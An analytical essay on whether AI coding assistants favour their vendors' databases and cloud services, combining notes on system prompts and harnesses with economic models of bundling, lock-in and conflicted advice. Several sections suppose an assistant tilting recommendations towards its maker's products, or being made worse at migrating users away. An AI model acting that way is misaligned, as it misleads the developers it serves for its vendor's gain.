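# AI coding assistants, bundling and platform lock-in: do AI vendors steer developers towards their own products?

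## Coding assistants, the choice of software tools, and the meaning of lock-in

A coding assistant is an AI product that writes or edits software in response to instructions. *The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants* (Lau and Guo, 2025) counts general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as coding assistants, since people also ask them for code, along with specialised products such as GitHub Copilot, which launched in 2021. Each of these products uses a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text and code to continue the text it is given.

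The companies that sell coding assistants often sell other things that programmers need. Microsoft owns GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, and the Azure cloud. Google and Amazon sell assistants and cloud computing. OpenAI and Anthropic sell other software makers access to their models. So when a developer asks an assistant to build something, the company that sells it may have a stake in which tools it picks. The worry is that the assistant will pick that company's own products, and that the developer will later find them expensive to leave. Here, "vendor" means the company that sells the assistant, and "provider" means a company whose services or interfaces the generated code calls. Sometimes they are the same company.

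### An app with a login, a database and hosting

A rowing club might want a website where members can book boats. The site would need a way to check who is signing in, a database for the bookings, and hosting, meaning a computer that stays on and sends the site to members' browsers. Hardly anyone builds all of this from scratch.

Some of what the site needs will come from libraries. A library is ready-made code for a common job, such as drawing a calendar, which the developer's program imports. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) points out that libraries from outside the programming language's standard set need separate installation and continuing maintenance. Their quality and licences therefore matter for as long as the site runs. The rest will come from cloud services, which are computing resources that customers rent on demand. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority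 (CMA) has investigated this market, and its *Summary of final decision* (2025) separates raw resources, such as processing and storage, from platform services, which help customers develop and run applications. The club could rent a bare machine and manage it, or pay more for a platform that does most of the managing.

A program uses a cloud service through the service's API (application programming interface), which defines the requests the service accepts and the form of its replies. Most providers also publish an SDK (software development kit), a package of code for making those requests from a particular programming language, so that developers don't have to write each request by hand.

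Each choice leaves provider-specific code behind. If the bookings go into DynamoDB, a database service on Amazon's cloud, the site's code will import Amazon's SDK and save each booking with PutItem, a request in a format that Amazon designed. PostgreSQL, a free database that all the large clouds offer, uses SQL, a language that many databases share, so moving to another host may require little more than copying the data and changing the database address. For hosting, Amazon's Lambda service requires the code to be a function with particular inputs, and a rival's service may require a different form. The login provider stores members' accounts and issues the identifiers that the site's code uses to tell members apart.

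A quick choice of login service can also largely determine which database a developer uses. Google's Firebase, for example, includes a login service and a database whose access rules can refer directly to the signed-in user. A developer who uses a different login service has to build that connection. The CMA's *Technical barriers working paper* (2024) calls this "asymmetry of integrations" and lists it, along with differences in features and interfaces, as a possible source of cost in moving between clouds.

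### Suggestion, answer, action

Developers used to make these decisions themselves, but their role has shrunk as coding assistants have changed. Lau and Guo describe three eras: autocomplete in 2021 and 2022, chat in 2023 and 2024, and a move towards agents from 2024.

An autocomplete suggestion appears as grey text at the cursor, and the developer presses Tab to accept it. The original Copilot based its suggestions on the lines around the cursor. Usually the developer had already imported a library, and the suggestion used it. The developer could read anything new before pressing Tab.

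Developers can consult a chat assistant earlier, sometimes before any code exists. If a developer asks for a boat-booking site, the assistant names a database and shows code for it. The developer may never learn what the alternatives were, but still has to copy the code into the project, install the package and open an account with the provider, and can ask at any of those steps why the assistant suggested that database.

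From a single request, a coding agent can work through many steps by itself, editing files across the project and running commands, including the command that installs a package. Users can approve each action or let the agent run. Even with approval switched on, the developer may see the choice of database only as another request to run an install command, or as one line in a long list of edits, after the agent has written code that depends on it. The edits also don't show any options the agent didn't consider.

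Some products also put the finished application online. Lau and Guo's examples include Firebase Studio, from Google, and v0, from the hosting company Vercel. They expect these tools to suit managers and marketers who do not read code. For these users, choosing a tool can also mean choosing where the application is hosted.

### Where the assistant's choice comes from

For *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, files and instructions, and they define an agent as a model plus a harness. An agent's preference for one database over another can come from either the model or the harness.

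A model's bias towards certain tools begins with its training data. If most tutorials for booking sites use one database, the model will tend to write code for that one. The vendor decides what goes into the data but wrote very little of it, and a popular product would be common in any vendor's data. The vendor then trains the model further, using chosen examples and rewarding some answers over others. The vendor controls this stage entirely, and outsiders see only the result. A bias towards the vendor's own products could enter here on purpose or by accident, for instance if the practice tasks happened to use the vendor's services.

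The agent program adds its own text to whatever the developer types. The main part is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions about the model's role, its limits and the form of its replies. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the program sends this prompt with every request. The vendor writes the prompt, and developers do not ordinarily see it. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar, a member of the company's technical staff, writes that a user's prompt is only a small part of what the model receives, and that users of Claude Code will likely never modify its system prompt.

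Outsiders can check some products' instructions more fully than others. Anthropic's *System prompts* page covers the company's chat apps but not its API. Claude Code's instructions were unpublished in September 2025, according to the blog post *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), though parts of them were visible while the program ran. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex downloads its prompts from the company's server, so OpenAI can revise them without the developer installing anything. They conclude that a tie between an agent program and one maker's models now has less to do with capability than with "who controls the update loop."

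Vendors can also put instructions into skills, short guides that the model opens when a task seems to call for them. Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models and has moved guidance on code review and verification into skills, so anyone who reads only the system prompt will miss some of the vendor's instructions. An unofficial copy of Claude Code's instructions on Mintlify, a documentation host, lists a built-in skill for Anthropic's developer platform. The skill is for people who want to call Claude and also for those who "need an AI/LLM and haven't chosen a platform yet." If the copy is accurate, that second clause directs undecided customers towards Anthropic, but only in choosing an AI model, so it doesn't affect the rowing club's choice of database.

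Vendors also choose the default settings. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI are each closely tied to their maker's models. Mistral's agent program integrates Mistral's own models more deeply and supports others as a fallback, while the open-source programs OpenHands and Aider work with more than a hundred models.

The vendor shares control over what an agent looks up or connects to. When the agent fetches a library's documentation from the web, it uses a search tool the vendor chose to find a page the library's provider wrote. Outside services often connect to an agent through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If the club's developer has connected one database company's tool, the agent may be able to create a database there with a single call, whereas using a rival would require filling in a sign-up form. The developer usually makes that connection, but the vendor may run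 the marketplace that offers the tool.

Developers can also guide the assistant through project files with names such as AGENTS.md, which contain what *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) calls project knowledge and developer intent. A line specifying PostgreSQL on the club's own server should settle the choice. Mistral's program explicitly ranks instructions from the user and the project's files above its ordinary defaults but below a class of instructions marked critical. The vendor's influence is likely to be greatest where the developer has not stated a preference, which is common in new projects and among people who do not know the options.

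### Bundling, tying, self-preferencing and lock-in

Bundling means selling two or more products together for one price, as when a single subscription covers a coding assistant and cloud hosting. The European Commission (2026), in guidelines on dominant companies adopted in September, calls a bundle "mixed" if customers can also buy the parts separately at a higher total price, and "pure" if they cannot buy them separately. Tying means selling one product only to buyers who also take another, as would happen if an assistant worked only on code stored with its vendor. A vendor can tie products by contract or by technical design, and the Commission includes products that work much worse without their companion.

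Self-preferencing is a company's use of its control over a ranking, interface or recommendation to favour its own products. It requires neither a joint price nor a condition. An assistant that kept suggesting its maker's database might qualify. But if the suggestions came from training data that nobody had arranged, they would be hard to call a use of control, even though the developer ends up with the same database. None of these practices is unlawful in itself. The European Commission notes that tying and bundling can bring customers better or more cost-effective products, and that no general rule makes self-preferencing a problem, even for a dominant company.

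A switching cost is the money and time a customer spends, and the risk they take, in moving to a rival product. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, says it arises when a customer has made an investment specific to the current seller and would have to make it again for a new one. The CMA divides a move between clouds into steps. For the rowing club, these would roughly mean redesigning the site for the new provider, setting up the services there, moving the bookings across, and testing the new version before switching off the old one.

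Customers are locked in when switching costs keep them with a supplier they would otherwise leave. Suppose a rival would save the club *g* pounds a month over the *T* months that the site will last, and moving would cost *S* pounds. The club gains by leaving if *gT* > *S*, and is locked in if *gT* is above zero but below *S*. If *g* is zero or negative, the club has no reason to leave, so it is not locked in however large *S* is. With a saving of £30 a month over four years, *gT* is £1,440, so a move that costs £2,000 is not worth making. If the current provider then raised its price by £12 a month, *gT* would rise to £2,016 and the club would gain by leaving. This shows one reason why "lock-in is seldom absolute," as Farrell and Klemperer (2006) write in *Coordination and Lock-In*.

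Multi-homing, the use of rival products side by side, weakens lock-in because the customer already has an alternative running. Developers can do this fairly easily with assistants, by paying for two and opening the same project in either. It is much harder with a single website's database, since two copies of the bookings would have to agree at every moment. A developer can therefore change assistants and still be stuck with what an assistant chose, because the DynamoDB requests stay in the code after the subscription is cancelled.

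### Four links

For the worry to be right, four things have to hold together:

1. The vendor has a motive to steer developers towards its other products.
2. The assistant's choices tilt towards those products.
3. Developers accept the choices.
4. Leaving afterwards is costly.

A coding assistant's preference for certain tools does not show that it favours its maker's products, and favouring those products does not show that developers are locked in, although both inferences are common in arguments on the subject. A model that always picked PostgreSQL would have a very strong preference that did not benefit its maker. A model could also favour its maker's services in every test, but developers might overrule it in practice, or accept its suggestion and easily switch to another service a year later.

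Economic theory can help explain whether vendors have a motive to steer developers towards their own products. They may not, because a vendor that earns its money from the assistant can lose customers through bad advice. The record of company conduct shows what vendors have done when they had the chance. Evidence that assistants favour their makers' products has to come from experiments that give several models the same task and compare models whose makers sell a relevant service with models whose makers do not. Without that comparison, favouritism can't be distinguished from a product's general popularity. Tests of agents in working projects are a further check, because a prompt on its own leaves out the existing code and project files that would normally narrow the choice.

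Surveys and usage data can provide evidence of whether developers accept a model's choice of tools, which tests of the model cannot establish. Surveys and usage data also help show how hard it is to switch providers, as do the findings of competition authorities, which can require companies to hand over information. Coding agents can rewrite a site for a new provider, so the tool that chose the club's database may also make it easier to replace. The club would still have to move its bookings and risk problems during the changeover.

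## Economic theory of bundling and switching costs

From the 1950s onwards, a group of economists and lawyers argued that even a company with a monopoly is wrong to expect a second source of profit from pushing another of its products. If they were right, a vendor with a popular coding assistant has less reason than it seems to push its own cloud services as well. Later theories of harmful bundling mostly start from their argument and drop one of its assumptions.

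### One monopoly profit

Suppose a company is the only maker of a product that costs £20 to make and that every customer values at £50. Customers also want a second product, which many firms make for £10 and sell at that price. If the company sells only the first product, it can charge £50 and earn £30. If it sells the two only as a bundle, customers will pay at most £60, because they can get the second product elsewhere for £10. The bundle costs £30 to make, so the company still earns £30, and bundling does not raise its profit. Whinston (1989), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, traces this argument to Aaron Director and the University of Chicago.

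The argument also applies to products that people use together. Whinston quotes an example from the legal scholar Richard Posner, in which a customer will pay up to $1 for a computation that takes one second of machine time and ten punch cards. Cards sell for 1 cent each, so the computer's owner can charge 90 cents for the machine time. If the customer instead had to buy the owner's cards at 10 cents each, the cards would cost the full $1 and the owner would have to give the machine time away.

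On this view, a monopolist that ties products must have some other motive. It may want to charge heavy users more, for instance, or save money by selling the products together.

### A rival with fixed costs

Whinston points out that the argument depends on assuming that any number of firms can make the second product at a constant cost per unit. Under that assumption, tying cannot drive those firms out or change the price, which is what people worry about. But many products have large fixed costs. A database company has to write and maintain its software whether it has ten customers or ten million, and if it loses enough sales it will close.

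His simplest case uses the numbers above with a few changes. Only two firms make the second product: the monopolist, at a cost of £15 per customer, and a rival, at a cost of £10. The rival also has fixed costs of £3 per potential customer, whether or not anyone buys. Customers value the second product at £25 and don't mind whose version they get. When the firms sell the products separately, the rival can charge just under £15. It makes all the sales and keeps £2 per customer after its fixed costs, while the monopolist earns £30 on the first product.

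Now the monopolist redesigns its products so that it can sell them only as a pair, which costs it £35 to make. A customer who chooses the rival has to give up the first product, worth £50. Even if the rival charged only its £10 cost, the monopolist could win every customer with a bundle at just under £60. The rival could not cover its fixed costs, so it leaves the market. The monopolist then raises the price of the bundle to £75 and earns £40 on each sale. Customers, who used to get £10 more in value than they paid, now pay the full value of what they get.

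If the rival had stayed, the monopolist would have earned only £25, less than the £30 it made without tying. So tying benefits the monopolist here only if it drives the rival out, and the rival will leave only if it believes the monopolist cannot go back to selling the products separately. Whinston proves that the monopolist gains nothing from tying in this case unless it can commit to it. He counts product design as a commitment because it is expensive to undo, unlike marketing decisions, which a company can easily change.

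Tying can also fail to help a monopolist against its rivals. If many buyers of the second product don't want the first, a bundle will not attract them and may even raise the rival's profits. If every use of the second product requires the first, as with Posner's computer and cards, the monopolist never gains by weakening competition in the second, because a cheaper second product lets it charge more for the first. Whinston finds that tying can still be profitable if customers have an inferior alternative to the first product, or if the second product has other uses that don't involve the first.

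### Protecting the first monopoly

A monopolist may also tie products to keep its existing monopoly. *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power* (Carlton and Waldman, 2002) shows how this could happen in industries where technology changes quickly. A small company might start by selling an add-on to the monopolist's product and later launch its own version of the main product. If the monopolist ties its own add-on to the main product, the small company loses sales that would have helped pay for that launch.

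Carlton and Waldman focus on entry costs and network externalities, the benefits that a product's users get from other people using it. They also show how a monopolist can use tying to extend its position into a newly emerging market. The Chicago argument has less force against the defensive motive, because the monopolist wants to keep earning its existing profit for longer rather than gain a second one.

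Excluding a rival through bundling may cost a monopolist very little. In *Tied and True Exclusion*, Nalebuff (2005) imagines that Microsoft sells Windows for 100 and a media player for 1, while another firm sells an equally good player. If Microsoft gives its player away and charges 101 for Windows, its customers pay the same total as before. The other firm can't match a price of zero because it has no operating system on which to recover the money. Nalebuff accepts that customers lose nothing at first, but they may lose later if a new operating system needs an independent media player and none is left.

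### Working out a bundle by hand

A bundle can be profitable even when there is no rival to exclude. Suppose a seller has two products, A and B, that cost nothing to supply. Each customer's values for A and B are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. At a price of *p*, a share 1 − *p* of customers will buy a product, so it brings in *p*(1 − *p*). The most profitable price is 0.50, which earns 0.25 from each product and 0.50 in total.

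If the seller offers only the pair, at a price *P*, people buy when their two values add up to at least *P*. For prices up to 1, the share who don't buy is *P*²/2, so revenue is *P*(1 − *P*²/2). Revenue is highest, at about 0.54, when *P* is √(2/3), or about 0.82, and two-thirds of customers buy. The bundle earns more than separate sales because people's values for the pair vary proportionally less than their values for one product. Someone who has little use for A may well want B, so a single price suits more people. Customers as a group also do slightly better, because the value they get beyond what they pay rises from 0.25 to 0.27. But someone who values A at 0.70 and B at 0.05 would buy A when it is sold separately and won't buy the bundle.

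Nalebuff (2004) argues in *Bundling as an Entry Barrier* that this gain is small and that bundling does much more to keep out a rival that has only one of the two products. To see why, suppose that in the same example an entrant offers an identical B at a price *q* after the seller has fixed its own prices. If the seller charges 0.50 for each product separately, the entrant can charge just under 0.50, take every buyer of B and earn almost 0.25.

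A customer will choose the entrant over the bundle only if they value A at less than *P* − *q*, the extra they would pay for the bundle, and B at more than *q*. The entrant therefore earns *q*(1 − *q*)(*P* − *q*). If the bundle is priced at 0.82, the entrant's most profitable price is about 0.30, and it earns about 0.11.

| | Separate prices of 0.50 | Bundle at 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's revenue with no entrant | 0.50 | 0.54 |
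| Entrant's best revenue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Seller's revenue after entry | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The entrant does badly because customers who want A will not leave the bundle to save a little on B. The discount is only part of the reason. Even with the bundle priced at 1.00, the sum of the two separate prices, the entrant could still earn only about 0.15.

If entering the market costs 0.15, an entrant would come in against separate prices of 0.50 but not against the bundle at 0.82. To keep entrants out of both markets without bundling, the seller would have to cut each price to about 0.18 and would earn only 0.30 in total. Nalebuff says that a bundle lets a company defend two products without a low price on each.

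The example depends on the seller being unable to respond to the entrant at once. If it could, the two firms would undercut each other on B until neither earned anything from it, and a bundle might then help the entrant. Whinston notes that bundling can raise a rival's profits when the two versions of a product are nearly identical, because it makes the firms' offers less alike. But the seller doesn't have to commit to the bundle, because bundling earns more than separate sales whether or not the entrant arrives. *On Bundling and Entry Deterrence* contrasts Nalebuff's model, which doesn't require commitment, with those of Whinston and of Carlton and Waldman, which do.

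A seller can also get much of this effect through a discount. Kobayashi (2005), in *Does Economics Provide a Reliable Guide to Regulating Commodity Bundling by Firms?*, retells another of Nalebuff's examples, in which a monopolist sells a buyer 50 units of its product at 50 each. The buyer also needs 20 units of a second product, which competing firms sell at its production cost of 10 a unit. The monopolist offers to cut its own price to 49 if the buyer also buys those 20 units from it at 11 each. The monopolist's total profit falls by 1 on its own product and rises by 20 on the second. The buyer pays 20 more for the second product but saves at least 50 on the first, so it gains by accepting. A competitor would have to charge about 8.50 a unit, well below its cost, to win the buyer back.

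### What customers gain from bundles

Firms with no monopoly to protect also sell bundles. Kobayashi's examples include burgers with fries, return flights, and computers with preinstalled software. He argues that most bundles exist because the products are cheaper to make or sell together, or because customers don't want to shop for each part. Economists seldom write papers about such obvious reasons, and many of their models deliberately leave them out. We therefore can't use models in which bundling does harm to judge whether the harm in a given case outweighs the savings.

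Bundles can also lower prices, an idea Kobayashi traces to Augustin Cournot in 1838. Suppose two monopolists sell products that are useful only together and cost nothing to supply, and a share 1 − *P* of customers will pay a combined price of *P*. If the companies set their prices independently, each will charge 1/3, because neither considers how its price reduces the other's sales. Customers will pay 2/3 for the pair, and a third of them will buy. A single company selling both would charge 1/2 and sell to half the customers. It would earn 0.25, compared with about 0.22 for the two monopolists combined, so both customers and sellers are better off with one price.

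For the rowing club's booking site, a bundle of assistant, database and hosting might mean one account, one bill and no keys to copy between services. The vendor can also test its agent on its own database and fix the agent's common mistakes. A volunteer who builds the site over a weekend may care more about this convenience than about the monthly price. Other database companies could offer some of it if the vendor let their tools connect as easily as its own.

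Economists who have shown how tying can do harm disagree about how suspicious courts should be of it. Carlton and Waldman (2005), in *How Economics Can Improve Antitrust Doctrine towards Tie-In Sales*, would rule out antitrust cases where the main product faces competition, and take a "highly conservative approach" where harm is possible. Nalebuff, by contrast, thinks a monopolist should find another way to achieve its savings if bundling would shut out equally efficient rivals.

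### A bargain followed by a high price

A bundle affects what customers buy today, while switching costs affect what they pay after choosing a seller, and can do so even if they buy only one product. Farrell and Klemperer start with two identical sellers and a customer who buys once in each of two periods. Neither seller can promise a price for the second period. Suppose serving the customer costs a seller £20 each time, and changing sellers would cost the customer £12.

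In the second period, the customer's current seller can charge £32, because the other would sell for as little as £20 but switching would cost the customer £12. Whoever wins the customer in the first period will therefore make £12 in the second, so both sellers are willing to lose up to £12 to win the customer. Competition drives the first-period price down to £8. The customer pays £40 in all, the same as for two purchases at £20 with no switching cost. In general, for a unit cost *c* and a switching cost *s*, the early price is *c* − *s* and the later price is *c* + *s*.

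The customer is locked in by the second period but has not lost any money overall. This is true even if the customer does not foresee the higher price, because the sellers do, and they compete for the later profit by passing it to the customer in advance. Klemperer says the central question in this literature is how far this early competition makes up for the lack of competition afterwards. Usually it does so only partly, for several reasons.

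If the sellers also fail to realise that switching will be expensive, they have no reason to offer an early discount, and the customer pays £20 and then £32, a total of £52. The customer's foresight also matters when the sellers' costs differ. Suppose one seller's cost will fall to £10 in the second period while the other's stays at £20. The lower-cost seller can charge £32 in the second period, because its rival can't go below £20. The higher-cost seller could charge only £22. A customer who looks ahead will insist on a larger early discount from the lower-cost seller and still pay £40 overall. A customer who compares only today's prices will also choose the lower-cost seller but pay about £50.

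Sellers offer bargains to attract new customers, but a large seller that has to charge everyone the same price will tend to set a high one, because it has more to gain from its installed base of customers than from winning new ones. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect. Small rivals can do well under that high price if they only want new customers. A rival that needs a large share of the market to survive will find it much harder, because it has to persuade the large seller's customers to switch.

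**Weak early competition.** A seller with no serious rival in the first period doesn't need to offer £8. Even with a rival, prices can't easily go below zero. If the unit cost were £5 and the switching cost £12, the early price would have to be −£7. Paying people to sign up attracts some who will never buy again, and sellers may spend the money on advertising instead.

The total comes to £40 only because the same person gets the bargain and later pays the £32. If a freelance developer chooses a host for its free credits and the rowing club pays the bills from the second year, the club gets none of the bargain that would compensate for those bills.

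Even when the total price is unaffected, the pattern of prices can cause waste. In Klemperer's example, a printer is cheap but its ink is expensive, so people buy a better printer than they need and then print too little. A seller can also exploit locked-in customers by letting quality decline, which is harder to prevent by contract than a price rise.

Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs probably raise prices and profits on balance, though they know of "no convincing empirical evidence" on profits beyond some laboratory support. There is better evidence that switching costs exist. They cite Shane Greenstein's study of US federal agencies that bought mainframe computers in the 1970s. He found that agencies tended to buy again from the same supplier, even after allowing for other reasons that supplier might suit them.

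### Network effects and add-ons

A product has network effects if it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it, as telephones do. The effect can also be indirect. When more people buy a type of computer, more companies write software for it, which attracts more buyers. Early choices therefore matter more than later ones, and a product can win because everyone expects it to. Klemperer notes that this favours established firms, and that products with an owner who can promote them have an advantage over open alternatives.

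The add-ons for an agent program could work the same way. If other companies write connectors and skills for the most popular program first, newcomers have a reason to choose it. This effect is much weaker when the add-ons follow a common standard, such as the Model Context Protocol, because a connector written for one program can work with others. Farrell and Klemperer warn that large firms may prefer their products to be incompatible with their rivals' for this reason.

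Switching costs also matter for bundling when customers buy add-ons. If customers find it troublesome to deal with several suppliers, a company with only one product is at a disadvantage even if no company bundles its products. Farrell and Klemperer say such a company may have to offer a full range to attract any customers.

### Applying the theory to an AI vendor

Conclusions drawn from the theory about a hypothetical vendor that sells a model, an agent program and cloud services are inferences, not evidence about any real company.

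Most of the harmful cases require something that customers can't easily get elsewhere, most obviously the model. If other companies' models are about as good, developers who dislike the vendor's cloud can use another assistant. A vendor with a much better model would have more power over them, but perhaps only until its rivals' next release. Such a short lead is a poor basis for the kind of long commitment Whinston describes. A less capable model that anyone could run would not remove the danger, because an inferior alternative to the main product is one of his exceptions.

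The vendor would also need to take enough sales from a rival that the rival could no longer cover its fixed costs. That seems unlikely if the rival is a large cloud company, because most of its customers may never use the vendor's assistant. A small company that sells only a login service or a database is more exposed because it depends on new projects. If agents start most of those projects, the company could lose the customers it needs without losing a direct comparison with the vendor's product.

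How firmly the vendor can commit to a tie depends on its form. If an agent program is designed to publish sites only on the vendor's own cloud, the tie would take some work to reverse. A default setting is easy to change in the next update, so a rival might reasonably wait for the vendor to change it. Waiting would not help against Nalebuff's kind of bundle, which is profitable for the vendor whether or not the rival leaves the market.

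Carlton and Waldman's defensive motive seems to fit the link between model and agent program better than the link between model and cloud. A company that makes an independent agent program earns money from developers, learns how they work, and might eventually train its own model. If a vendor made its model cheaper inside its own agent program, it would take some of that company's customers, leaving the company less money to train a competing model.

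The bundling example assumed that extra copies cost nothing. This is roughly true of ordinary software, but an AI model uses computing power every time it runs. If each product in the example costs 0.25 to supply, separate sales earn a profit of about 0.28, while the best bundle, now priced at 1.00, earns only 0.25. The bundle earns less because the vendor pays to supply products that some buyers hardly want. The vendor might still bundle to keep a rival out. Usage limits or separate charges for heavy use would reduce the cost.

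Since the cloud services are harder to leave than the assistant, the vendor could sell the assistant below cost and recover the money from hosting. A cheap subscription would fit both that strategy and ordinary competition between assistants, so the price alone can't show which is happening. The discount may be fair compensation for the hosting charges if the same person pays for both and several vendors are competing for them, but not if the developer gets the cheap assistant while a client pays for the hosting, or if nobody noticed that the agent was choosing a host.

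Coding agents could also make it cheaper to move a site. Suppose a seller charges a customer £8 in the first period because it expects a switching cost of £12, and a better agent then cuts that cost to £3. The seller can charge only £23 in the second period, so it takes in £31 for a service that cost it £40. A vendor with many cloud customers therefore has some reason not to make its agent especially good at moving sites to other clouds. A vendor with no cloud business has the opposite incentive, because it could sell its agent to customers who want to leave their current cloud.

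## Economic theory of advice from a seller with its own products

A vendor can bring developers to its cloud through its assistant's recommendations alone, without a bundle or a special price. Economists have mostly studied this conflict of interest in human advisers, such as mortgage brokers who earn commission on some loans or doctors who accept gifts from drug companies. These advisers gain from recommending the product that pays them most, but they can also lose by giving bad advice.

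### A rule for recommending

Suppose an assistant could recommend either its vendor's database or a rival's, and that each has a quality score, *Q*, for the project in hand. The vendor earns an extra margin, *M*, if the developer takes its own. A vendor that weighs profit against quality will want the assistant to recommend its own database when

*Q*(own) + *λM* > *Q*(rival)

The weight *λ* is how much quality the vendor will give up for each extra pound. If *λ* is zero, the advice is impartial.

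Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, derive a rule that can be written this way. In their model only one of two products suits the customer, and the adviser knows the probability *q* that it is product A. The sellers pay commissions of *f*(A) and *f*(B). An unsuitable sale costs the adviser *w*, which could be a fine, lost business or a professional's concern for the customer. The expected cost is (1 − *q*)*w* if the adviser recommends A and *qw* if the adviser recommends B, so A is the better choice for the adviser when

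*q* + (*f*(A) − *f*(B))/*w* ≥ 1 − *q*

Here a product's quality is its chance of being the suitable one, the extra margin is the difference in commissions, and *λ* is 1/*w*.

Suppose the vendor earns £20 more when a developer uses its own database, and loses £100 when it makes an unsuitable recommendation. The extra £20 then affects its choice as much as adding 0.20 to the probability that its own database is the right one. If that probability is 0.42 and the rival's is 0.58, the vendor recommends its own database, because 0.62 is more than 0.58. It does so whenever its own database's probability is above 0.40. If an unsuitable recommendation cost it £500, the £20 would add only 0.04, and the vendor would recommend the rival's database.

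Brokers and vendors selling their own products may have more similar incentives than it seems, even though a broker receives only a commission and a vendor keeps the whole margin. In Inderst and Ottaviani (2010), *How (Not) to Pay for Advice*, a seller with no production costs does best by passing its entire price to the adviser as commission and taking its profit through a separate fixed payment. The adviser then has as much reason to sell the product as its owner does.

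### What bad advice costs the adviser

The cost *w* depends on what users do. Suppose a user discovers an unsuitable choice with probability *d*, and then leaves with probability *l*. If the user leaves, the vendor loses *F* pounds of future profit. Whether or not the user leaves, the vendor also loses *R* pounds from other people who hear about the unsuitable choice. Then *w* = *d*(*lF* + *R*). In the table, the extra margin is always £20 and the future profit *F* is always £400.

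| Chance of discovery | Chance of leaving | Loss from other users | Cost of bad advice | Own product needs a chance above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | £0 | £20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | £0 | £100 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | £0 | £200 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | £600 | £500 | 0.48 |

In the first row, bad advice costs the vendor no more than the extra margin it earns on its own product, so it recommends that product whatever the customer needs. Inderst and Ottaviani add that such an adviser won't try to learn those needs, because knowing them wouldn't change the recommendation.

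A user who checks the advice before acting on it restrains the vendor more directly, because the vendor does not earn the £20 if the user rejects the database.

Rival advisers make it easier for a customer to leave, which raises *l*, but they may also reduce *F*, the profit a vendor can expect from keeping that customer. If *l* doubles and *F* halves, the risk of losing the customer is no stronger a deterrent than before. Inderst and Ottaviani's 2011 paper includes a version in which an adviser risks losing its future commissions, and notes that present profits may weigh more heavily when the adviser expects competition to intensify.

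### Commissions and customers who trust the advice

Commissions don't always distort advice. Inderst and Ottaviani find that when two sellers have the same costs, they pay the same commission, and the advice is impartial however little the adviser cares about suitability. When one seller has lower costs, it pays a higher commission and the adviser recommends its product more often. Some of those extra recommendations are efficient. If the right product is worth £100 more to the customer than the wrong one, and product A costs £10 less to supply than product B, an adviser acting for everyone's benefit would recommend A whenever its chance of being right was above 0.45.

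Forcing advisers to disclose their commissions therefore has mixed results. Disclosure lowers both sellers' commissions, but it lowers the cheaper seller's by more, so advisers recommend the cheaper product less often. This helps when advisers care little about suitability, because they were recommending that product too often. It does harm when they care a great deal, because they were already recommending it too seldom.

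Equal commissions from two sellers offset each other, but if rival database companies don't pay an AI vendor for recommendations, nothing offsets the vendor's margin on its own database.

The effect of commissions also depends on whether customers know that the adviser has a financial interest. The 2010 paper compares "wary" customers, who allow for commissions even when they can't see them, with "naive" ones, who assume the advice is impartial. With naive customers, the seller raises both its price and the commission, and the adviser charges no fee, so customers pay for the advice through the price of the product. With wary customers, commissions can be useful because they give the adviser a reason to learn when a specialised product would suit them.

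Some evidence suggests that people trust advisers too much. Inderst and Ottaviani cite an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore in which people guessed the number of coins in a jar, with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. The guessers' estimates were 28% higher when advisers earned more for high guesses than when advisers earned more for accurate ones.

### An adviser that owns one of the sellers

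*A Model of Biased Intermediation* (De Cornière and Taylor, 2019) studies an adviser that belongs to the same company as one of two sellers. Informed customers choose for themselves, while the rest follow the adviser's recommendation. The adviser sends some of them to its own company's product even though they would have done better with the rival's.

Whether this harms customers depends on how the favoured seller makes more money from each of them. De Cornière and Taylor say that the seller's and customers' interests conflict if it earns more by giving them a worse deal, such as a higher price. Their interests align if it earns more by offering something better, as when a free service earns more from advertisers as its quality improves.

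In one case of the model, two sellers have no costs and compete only on price. Customers differ in which product suits them, and the best fit is worth £30 more than the worst. With impartial advice, each seller charges £30 and serves half the market. If four-fifths of customers rely on the adviser and it sends a quarter of them to the wrong seller, the favoured seller raises its price to £34 and its rival cuts to £26. The favoured seller still wins 57% of customers. Averaged over the whole market, it gains £4.27 per customer and the rival loses £3.73, so the rival couldn't afford to pay the adviser to stop.

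Under congruence, biased advice can benefit customers instead of harming them. Suppose two sellers have 1,000 customers each, and either could make an improvement that has a one-off cost of £1,100 and brings in £1 more per customer. Neither would make it, because it would bring in only £1,000. If biased advice moves 200 customers from one seller to the other, the favoured seller would earn £1,200 from the improvement, so it makes it. Some customers now have the less suitable product, but that product is better than before. De Cornière and Taylor find that customers as a group can gain if improving quality is cheap enough and a poor fit doesn't matter much.

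Cloud services have features of both cases. A vendor with more captive customers might charge more for storage, or it might spend more on a login service whose development cost it can now spread over more projects. So a tilt towards the vendor's products doesn't by itself show that developers are worse off.

Which remedies work also depends on this distinction. Under conflict, customers gain if the adviser has a duty to give objective advice, if they are told how biased it is, or if it is separated from the seller. Under congruence, disclosure may change nothing, and separation leaves customers worse off because the favoured seller invests less. Requiring the adviser to recommend each seller half the time fails in both cases, because each seller is then guaranteed half of the customers who rely on advice and competes only for the others. Under such a rule, a coding assistant choosing between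 two databases would have to build half of its users' projects on each, however good either became.

### Platforms that sell on their own marketplaces

Amazon runs a marketplace where it sells its own goods alongside those of other companies. Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022), in *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?*, compare ways of regulating this dual role. They find that banning it can harm consumers, even if the platform would otherwise copy other sellers' products and favour its own. In the cases they consider most realistic, it is better to let the platform sell but prevent the copying and favouritism.

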